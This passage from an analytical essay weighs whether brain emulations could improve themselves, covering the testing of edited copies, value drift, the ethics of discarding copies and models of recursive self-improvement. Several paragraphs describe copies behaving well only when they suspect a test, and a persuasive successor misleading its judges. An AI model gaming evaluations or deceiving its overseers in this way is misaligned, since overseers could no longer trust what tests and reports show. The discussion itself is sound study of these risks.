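The average change to a working brain does harm, so most of the altered copies would be worse off than the original. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects that such experiments would usually leave copies "cognitively impaired or mentally ill" and only occasionally make one more productive.

The few improvements would be hard to spot among lucky copies. Suppose that one change in 10,000 truly helps, that a test passes 80% of the helpful changes, and that it also passes 1% of the others by chance. A million copies would then fare as follows:

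| | Helpful changes left | Other changes left | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one test | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| After two tests | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| After three tests | 51 | 1 | 98% |

After one test, more than 99% of the apparent successes are flukes. Three tests are enough to weed them out if luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the next. But the tests won't catch a change that improves scores while damaging something they don't measure.

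The tests would take a long time. A seizure shows up within seconds and a loss of vocabulary within minutes, so quick checks could remove the worst cases. But an improvement in mathematical research might take a subjective year or more to recognise, because even good mathematicians have unproductive months. At 1,000 times human speed, a year-long trial would take less than nine hours. But if the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed, as Hanson expects, a million copies at that speed would cost as much as a billion at human speed. A hundred generations of year-long trials would still take more than a month, because each generation could start only after the previous one had finished.

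A team could make the search less wasteful by limiting its changes to differences that already occur among healthy people, such as slightly more of a certain receptor, since those are known to be survivable. Such changes would still be safer in a growing brain than in an adult one, where other parts have adjusted to the old arrangement. The team could also avoid editing neurons and, as Shulman suggests, select among copies taught in different ways. Bad teaching would waste a copy's time but would be much less likely than a bad edit to make it ill.

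With enough computing power, selection could plausibly find a few useful changes that no one would have thought of. It is far less suited to finding improvements that need several changes at once, because there are so many combinations to test.

### Replacing parts and redesigning the whole

A further step would be to replace a part of the brain with a better one. The closest existing experiments concern the hippocampus. Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from this region while epilepsy patients did memory tasks, and modeled how activity in one part of it led to activity in another when a patient remembered correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the patterns the model predicted. In 2018 they reported that the patients' memory had improved by about 35%.

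The device's stimulation was more specific than that used by Ezzyat and colleagues, because it supplied signals in the patient's own neural code. However, it didn't replace the hippocampus, the patients' memories had plenty of room to improve, and the model only imitated healthy processing. In an emulation, engineers could record every signal going into and out of a region for subjective years, train an artificial network to reproduce them, and swap the network in once it was accurate enough. The mathematician would then remember as well as before, but no better, because the network would also reproduce her hippocampus's failures.

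To do better, the engineers would need to know what the signals are for. They might enlarge the new part so that it stored more, but the rest of her brain would have learned to use the old one. The visual cortex, for instance, corrects for lighting, so that a blue cup looks blue in both yellow and red light. The codic cortex, the proposed new sense for computer code, would similarly have to recognise when two differently written programs do the same thing. Engineers can state that requirement precisely, and perhaps build a network that meets it. They would still have to connect the network to a brain that has never had such a sense, and nobody knows what form the signals should take for her to experience them as perception rather than noise. She might learn to use them over months, as patients learn to use electrodes.

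Redesigning the mind as a whole offers the largest possible gains. To illustrate what better methods can achieve, Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. If the brain's methods had even a small fraction of that room for improvement, an upload could become far more capable.

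But the programmers knew exactly what the planning software had to calculate and could check every answer, while no such specification exists for the mathematician. If engineers rewrote her reasoning to solve certain problems faster, they might leave out a habit of doubt, or a fondness for odd examples, that had led to her best work. Salamon warns that once people start editing, brains "can become inhuman fast". At some point the engineers would be building an artificial intelligence that used parts of her brain, and we would learn little from its success about whether uploaded people can improve.

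### What tests could miss

Uploads would at least allow better trials than medicine can run. The team could compare each altered copy with an unaltered one that started from the same saved state and had the same training. The people judging the results would not need to know which copy had been altered.

Even a perfect comparison can miss side effects that nobody measures. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned faster and remembered longer on several tests. Two years later, Feng Wei and colleagues reported that mice of this kind responded more strongly to lasting pain. The memory tests could not have revealed this, so researchers had to think of testing pain separately.

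Rare harms are also difficult to rule out because tests can easily miss them. If a thousand altered copies each live for a year and none has a breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 per year. (At that rate, the chance of seeing no breakdowns is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5%.) An upload that lived for a subjective century would then have a 26% chance of breaking down. Sotala recommends long and intensive tests because of such delayed problems, but reducing the risk that could go undetected by a factor of ten takes ten times as many years of testing.

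The unaltered copies might not be a sound standard either. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) treats it as an open problem to specify a brain simulation accurate enough not to be "crazy or psychotic". If emulation had made the mathematician slightly paranoid, comparing two copies of the emulation would not reveal it. The team would also need to compare both copies with what people knew of her before the scan.

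A copy would have a reason to cheat if it knew the team would stop it for failing a test. The team could hide the tests. Hanson imagines uploads agreeing to enter simulated situations that they can't distinguish from reality, and Shulman adds staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. A clever copy might still suspect a test whenever a situation looked too convenient. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, selection would favour copies that are good at recognising tests.

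Sotala mentions formal proof as an alternative to experiment. A proof would cover every situation, including those no tester had imagined. But it would have to start from a precise statement of what must not change, and nobody knows how to translate a requirement like "she still cares about finding the truth" into a statement about synapses.

### The altered mind as its own judge

The altered upload is best placed to say whether a change feels like an improvement, but the change may have damaged her judgement. In 2013 Irena Ilieva and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a stimulant made of amphetamine salts or a placebo, and tested their memory, creativity and intelligence. The drug did little to improve their scores, but the volunteers thought they had performed better on it.

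An upload could go much further wrong by changing itself so that it seems to be reaching its goals when it isn't, which engineers call wireheading. In Sotala's example, an upload grieving for dead friends gives itself the delusion that they are alive. The mathematician might do something similar by accident. If an edit strengthened her feeling that a proof is right, she would report many more breakthroughs, and any search that relied on her reports would count the edit as a success. Proof-checking software could quickly detect her mistakes, but it couldn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving, so an edit that made every theorem seem profound could go undetected for much longer.

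Changes to what she cares about are harder still to judge. Random edits to poorly understood circuits would very likely cause some unintended changes of this kind, known as value drift. Tumours and injuries can alter a person's conscience or kindness without much affecting their intelligence, so high test scores would not show that her character was intact. The altered upload would probably approve of her new values, because she would judge them by those same values. In the comments on *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant makes a similar point about how people usually endorse the ways they have changed in ordinary life. The participant guesses that about 70% of this endorsement is a tautology, since everyone values what they now value, 20% is a way of justifying past decisions, and only 10% reflects changes that the earlier self would also have accepted.

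An upload whose values have changed has no reason to want her old ones back, so small changes can accumulate. Suppose for simplicity that values could be counted, and that each version approved any successor that kept at least 99% of its own. After 100 generations, as little as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original's values might remain.

A copy of the original could prevent this by judging every generation. If she compared each candidate's values with her own, rather than with its immediate predecessor's, and rejected any candidate that kept less than 99% of hers, the total loss would never exceed 1%. The team could restart her from the same snapshot each time to prevent fatigue and changes in her values. Shulman proposes restarting working copies in the same way to keep their loyalties constant. Several unaltered colleagues could judge alongside her, since she might favor her own successors.

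An unaltered judge can check a proof that she could never have found, but she might not be able to check a plan, or tell when a much more persuasive successor was misleading her. So unaltered judges are most reliable when the altered copies are only somewhat more able than they are, and much less useful for the very large improvements that the strong conclusion requires. A successor could be made to explain itself slowly and in detail while the judges ran many times faster. This would give them more time to study the explanation but would not guarantee that they understood it.

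A fixed judge could also be too strict. People's values change as they learn, and few adults wish that their 15-year-old self could have vetoed those changes. If an upload discovered that she was wrong to neglect her friends, the judge would count the change as drift, but most people would call it growth. The team might let the judge read the successor's reasons before deciding, but that would bring back the danger of persuasion.

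Slower progress would make all this easier. If each generation had subjective decades before the next change, the improved copies could study how their values had changed and help design safer edits. The team could also stop after a few modest gains, but rivals might not wait. Shulman expects that if uploads competed fiercely for work, even small productivity gains would spread, including those that raised the risk of insanity or changed values. The people who experimented on themselves might also not be the most careful, since they would have to be willing to make a great many broken copies of themselves.

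### The copies that fail

If a million altered copies each lived for one subjective year, a single generation of the search would contain a million years of life, and much of it might be spent in confusion, fear or pain. Whether this matters morally depends on whether emulations can have experiences. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In *Uploading the Mind*, a Live Science interview about this work, Anders Sandberg says that a human emulation's suffering would be as bad as any human's, and that people who doubt whether emulations feel anything should still treat them as if they did.

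Sandberg was thinking partly of accidents. Flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after and might have no right to switch off. The case against a blind search is stronger, since the team would know beforehand that most of the copies would be damaged. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* holds that it is generally wrong to create a person whose life one expects not to be worth living, and that being designed does not lower anyone's moral status. A psychotic copy might not have a good life, even if a slightly forgetful one could.

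The mathematician could consent in advance, and she might not mind. Hanson expects uploads to regard the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their life they choose not to remember. *Book Review* (2016), a discussion of Hanson's book, compares this to handing a task back to another version of oneself, and notes that uploads who think this way would be the ones who volunteer. Sandberg, too, says an emulation restored from a backup suffers only a partial death, because it loses just what happened since the backup. But he leaves open whether someone may volunteer on these terms for a very painful or lethal experiment, which current rules for self-experimentation forbid.

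Deleting a copy most needs consent when the copy has run for a long time or its desires have been edited, but the original's consent is least convincing in these cases. A copy deleted after an hour loses an hour of experience, while one deleted after a year has made discoveries, and perhaps friends, that are not in any backup. An edit that changes what a copy wants may also change its willingness to die, so the team could end up deleting a copy that objects, even though the original agreed to the experiment.

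The team could run the search more gently by starting with brief trials, stopping a copy at the first sign of distress, and leaving out simulated pain where the test doesn't need it. It could also store failed copies instead of deleting them, in the hope of repairing them later. At a petabyte each, a million copies would take up a zettabyte, which is expensive but plausible for a society that can run them. Even with these measures, treating copies well would conflict with testing them thoroughly, which requires running them for long periods and sometimes deceiving them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue more generally that if artificial minds deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to make sure that they are safe without mistreating them. Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* says that people must settle who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing before the technology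 matures. If that led to a ban on trials with copies likely to suffer, uploads could rarely use blind selection to increase their abilities and would depend much more on understanding their own brains.

Even if a change succeeds, it is still unclear whether the improved mind is the mathematician. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters is whether memories, intentions and character connect each stage of a life to the next. On this view, she could survive many small changes even if the last version had little in common with the first. Shulman also reports a survey in which slightly over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. In Horgan's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider says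 that uploading would only create a double, and that she would choose slow, biological enhancements to be safe. If Schneider is right, the mathematician died in the scanner and later edits cannot affect her survival, though her upload may still wonder whether it would survive the next edit.

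## Whether improvements would lead to further improvements

Suppose the team finds a change that passes its tests and gives our mathematician a better memory. The sixth premise of the optimistic argument is that this gain would make the next one easier. The strong conclusion, runaway growth, depends on this premise, but the modest conclusion doesn't.

### Practising the piano

Self-improvement is merely repeated if each gain leaves the ability to make further gains unchanged, as when someone memorises ten more digits of pi every day but never gets quicker at it. In recursive self-improvement, each gain also increases that ability.

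Ordinary piano practice already looks recursive, because an experienced pianist learns a new piece much faster than a beginner does, and she became experienced by learning pieces. Yet practice hasn't led to runaway improvement in pianists. One possible explanation is that a pianist has only a few separate levels of skill, such as playing, learning to play and perhaps learning how to learn, and that each skill improves the one below it but not itself.

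The reply goes too far, because learning one sonata does make the next one easier. But this feedback eventually runs out. Suppose a beginner's first sonata takes 100 hours. Practice can eliminate up to 80 of those hours, and each sonata removes a tenth of what remains of the 80. The twenty-first sonata will take about 30 hours, but none will take less than 20. The pianist's improvement is recursive at first and later almost entirely repeated, because practice doesn't change what sets the 20-hour minimum. Almost any learner gets some feedback, so the sixth premise requires feedback that is strong and lasting.

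### A fixed mind and a mind that changes itself

An upload might be able to change whatever sets such a minimum. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange of blog posts, mostly from 2008, about how quickly a machine could improve itself. Yudkowsky argues that human progress has so far come from nearly fixed minds. Evolution built the brain, which has hardly changed in the last ten thousand years. People with such brains discovered methods such as science, used them to gain knowledge, and used that knowledge to build things like bridges.

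A mind that could rewrite its own workings would add a new feedback loop, because one improvement could help it make the next. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI looks for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If its own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one and approach the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compares the difference to interest on a bond. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, it pays $300 over 30 years. If the owner instead reinvests every payment at the same 10%, the $100 grows to about $1,745. In the first case, progress *y* depends only on time, so *y* = *f*(*t*). In the second, the rate of progress depends on the progress so far, so d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

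The second equation doesn't guarantee fast growth. A compiler that makes programs run faster can compile its own code, but this speeds it up only once, perhaps by 50%. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb but then ran out of useful revisions. Yudkowsky expects a self-modifying mind either to stall like these programs or to improve explosively, because anything in between would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

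Yudkowsky was not thinking of uploads. In the same debate, he describes them as people made of silicon instead of carbon, with brains that would be hard to modify without superhuman intelligence. Billy Brown had said something similar in 1999.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers formulates the assumption behind an intelligence explosion as the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every designer could produce a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor would be 117 times as intelligent as the first designer.

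Chalmers describes three ways in which the thesis could fail. One is an upper limit on intelligence, though a limit near the human level is unlikely. Another is diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. These multiply to

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The upload would never get more than about 21% above its starting point, and the first three rounds alone would bring it to 18%.

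Returns can also diminish without imposing a ceiling. If the first gain were 10%, and later ones were a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, the total would grow without limit, but extremely slowly. Doubling the upload's intelligence would take more than 600 rounds, and multiplying it by ten would take about six billion.

The thesis could also fail because more intelligent minds are not always better designers. This is a serious risk for our mathematician, because a better memory for theorems would help her prove more of them, but improving her brain again is a problem in neuroscience and engineering. Chalmers points out that an explosion needs only one ability that amplifies itself. For uploads, the obvious candidate is skill at analysing and altering emulated brains. Mathematical ability would then improve too if it drew on the same mental resources, or if very skilled brain engineers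 chose to improve mathematicians' brains.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of these obstacles, but suspects that a 10% gain in ability would more often lead to a bigger gain. Chalmers notes that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing could choose every part of a new machine, whereas someone improving an emulated brain has to work with parts that evolution and experience have already made interdependent.

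The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks steady on the usual rating scale but exponential on a more basic measure of strength, because the usual scale is the logarithm of that measure. Chalmers accepts that the argument for an explosion could likewise succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Counting something concrete, such as how many researchers a computer can run, avoids this difficulty.

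### Shulman's model

Carl Shulman's contribution to Hanson and Yudkowsky does this. Shulman imagines a project that can run an upload of one of its engineers for less than it costs to hire another engineer. It fills its laboratory with uploads and sets them to work on making the emulation software more efficient. The model has three quantities:

- *s* is the project's stock of knowledge, measured as the total researcher-years it has spent on improving emulations.
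- *h* is the amount of computer hardware it has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers it can run on one unit of hardware, which depends on *s*.

The number of researchers at work is *h* × *e*, and each adds one researcher-year of knowledge per year, so

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

More knowledge makes the software more efficient, more efficient software runs more researchers, and more researchers produce knowledge faster.

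Shulman leaves open exactly how *e* depends on *s*, and the outcome depends mainly on that. As an illustration, let *e* be proportional to *s*^*p*. If *p* is 1, doubling the stock of knowledge doubles the number of researchers each machine can run. If *p* is 0.5, doubling it adds only 41%, and if *p* is 1.5, it adds 183%. Suppose that the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and 1,000 researchers, and never gets more hardware. Its stock of knowledge then grows as follows:

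| Value of *p* | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 20,000 | 25,000 | 29,000 |
| 0.5 | 22,500 | 30,600 | 38,000 |
| 1 | 27,200 | 44,800 | 66,900 |
| 1.5 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 4,000,000 |

When *p* is 1.5, the equation gives an infinite stock of knowledge at year 20, so it must stop applying to a real project before then. When *p* is 0.5, the project can run 50 more researchers each year. Its percentage growth keeps slowing, but the project never stalls. Yudkowsky's choice between stalling and exploding therefore leaves out the possibility that improvement continues indefinitely at a pace people could follow.

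Shulman thought the amount of hardware could decide the outcome. With little hardware, diminishing returns might offset each gain in efficiency, while a government that gave the project its server farms could set off an explosion. In the illustration, by contrast, ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If *p* is 1, the doubling time falls from about seven years to about eight months. If *p* is 0.5, percentage growth still slows, though people watching a much larger project might not notice the slowdown for some time.

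### What current AI research suggests

Research on AI offers a rough guide to *p*, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so *p* is about 1. This puts AI research near the border between slowing and accelerating growth, where a small error in the data could reverse the forecast. For software in general, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it plausible that returns are high enough for growth like that in the table's last row, but finds the evidence inconclusive.

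*p* could well be lower for uploads, because emulation software has to keep reproducing a particular brain, whereas AI developers can switch to a completely different design if it works better. Shulman's equation also counts a full year of progress for every researcher. Ord describes a correction economists make because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The correction would be large for copies of one person, who tend to have the same ideas.

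Even in the table's last row, the project only gets more researchers from each machine, not cleverer ones. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly compares efficiency gains to population growth.

Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make emulation software a thousand times more efficient without driving the uploads insane could also upgrade them. This is convincing if the gain comes from replacing the brain's methods with better ones, since that requires knowing what the methods are for. It is less convincing if the gain comes from using less computation for each neuron, because an engineer could do that by finding out how precisely a neuron must be simulated, without learning anything about thought.

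Cunningham and colleagues also examine a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research on algorithms. They estimate that, without more staff or hardware, this loop could keep accelerating only if each additional point on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. After models had gained about 16 points, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating, though it seems to be getting stronger.

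These figures show that improvements can lead to further improvements without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration, though the figures themselves don't apply to uploads. If the mathematician's team made several improvements in succession, it could check for such an acceleration by recording how much each one shortened the search for the next.

### Hanson's replies

Robin Hanson expected the first uploads to become cheaper to run, perhaps by several factors of ten, as engineers cut unnecessary detail from the emulation. But he thought these easy gains would soon run out, leaving thousands of small improvements that take a lot of work to find. He expected attempts to reorganise minds to follow the same pattern. A much richer economy could afford to work on the harder problems, so he predicted a new, faster rate of economic growth, with no single project getting far ahead of the others.

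Hanson's historical example is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and its tools had not made it dramatically more productive, even at improving tools. The example shows that a strong vision and a real feedback loop can still produce little growth. But Engelbart's tools did not change the engineers' brains, so the example is weaker evidence about minds that can change themselves.

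Hanson also compares minds to cities. New York works well, but nobody understands at a deep level why, and a planner with a grand theory couldn't design a far better city in one attempt. The city's success depends on countless details that have adapted to each other, and Hanson thinks the same is true of minds. This is a good argument against a sudden leap after one great insight, but a weaker one against improvement through a long series of small changes. Cities have improved that way, and fast uploads could go through such a series quickly.

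Yudkowsky argues against diminishing returns by pointing to human evolution. Its later stages did not take ten times as long as its earlier ones, so natural selection apparently found improvements at a steady or rising rate up to the human level. But selection was changing how brains grow, over many generations, whereas the team has to alter an adult brain. The rate up to the human level also doesn't show whether improvements get harder to find above it.

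Hanson's other main reply was that gains would spread. Competitors would learn from leaks and from each other's products, so the leading project would probably be no more than about a year ahead. Shulman answered that the leader would get its researchers at cost while its rivals paid full wages, and that copies of carefully chosen people could keep secrets. Hanson objected that the leader would give up the income its upload researchers could earn elsewhere. The economist James Miller added that a promising rival could borrow the money to catch up.

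The economic objections are sound, but for very fast uploads a year's lead could mean centuries of subjective time. Hanson's estimate is much more reassuring if the first uploads are slow and expensive. Either way, competition mainly affects which project gets ahead. If discoveries spread, every laboratory can build on them, and uploads as a group might surpass humans sooner than if one project kept its methods secret.

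### Would an improved mind be harder to understand?

In Shulman's model, knowledge accumulates about a problem that stays the same, but when a mind studies itself, each improvement also changes what it has to understand.

Some changes would clearly help with further improvements. A larger working memory, for example, might let the mathematician follow more circuits at once. One discovery can also make another easier, since learning how one region codes its signals may help the team decode the next.

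But most of what the team knows would be about ordinary human brains, and each change would make her brain less like them. Ord mentions strain from a system's growing complexity among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion long before it reached the best possible design.

The outcome then depends on whether her ability to understand brains grows faster than the difficulty of understanding her own. Suppose her first improvement takes ten subjective years of research, and each improvement makes her 10% better at such research. If each also makes her brain 20% harder to understand, every improvement takes about 9% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes 24 years. If each makes her brain only 5% harder to understand, every improvement takes less time than the last, and the eleventh takes about six years. In that case, even an infinite number of improvements would take only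 220 years in total.

Infinitely many improvements are impossible, and Ord explains why. An improvement can't contribute to the next until someone has found it, tested it and put it to use, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Growth can become infinite by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Testing sets a minimum generation time for the mathematician, because some harms take months to appear. If every change needed a subjective year of trials, she could gain at most 10% a year. At that rate, her research ability would still double about every seven subjective years, or less than three calendar days at 1,000 times human speed. But the minimum might rise, because larger changes to a less familiar mind would need longer trials.

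The team has some control over how quickly the difficulty grows. If it replaced parts of the mathematician's brain only with designed ones, and documented the inputs and outputs of each, her mind could become easier to understand with each replacement. The first replacements would be the hardest, because the team would have to work out what the evolved parts were doing. Later ones could build on parts the team already understood. But each replacement would also leave less of the original mathematician to improve.
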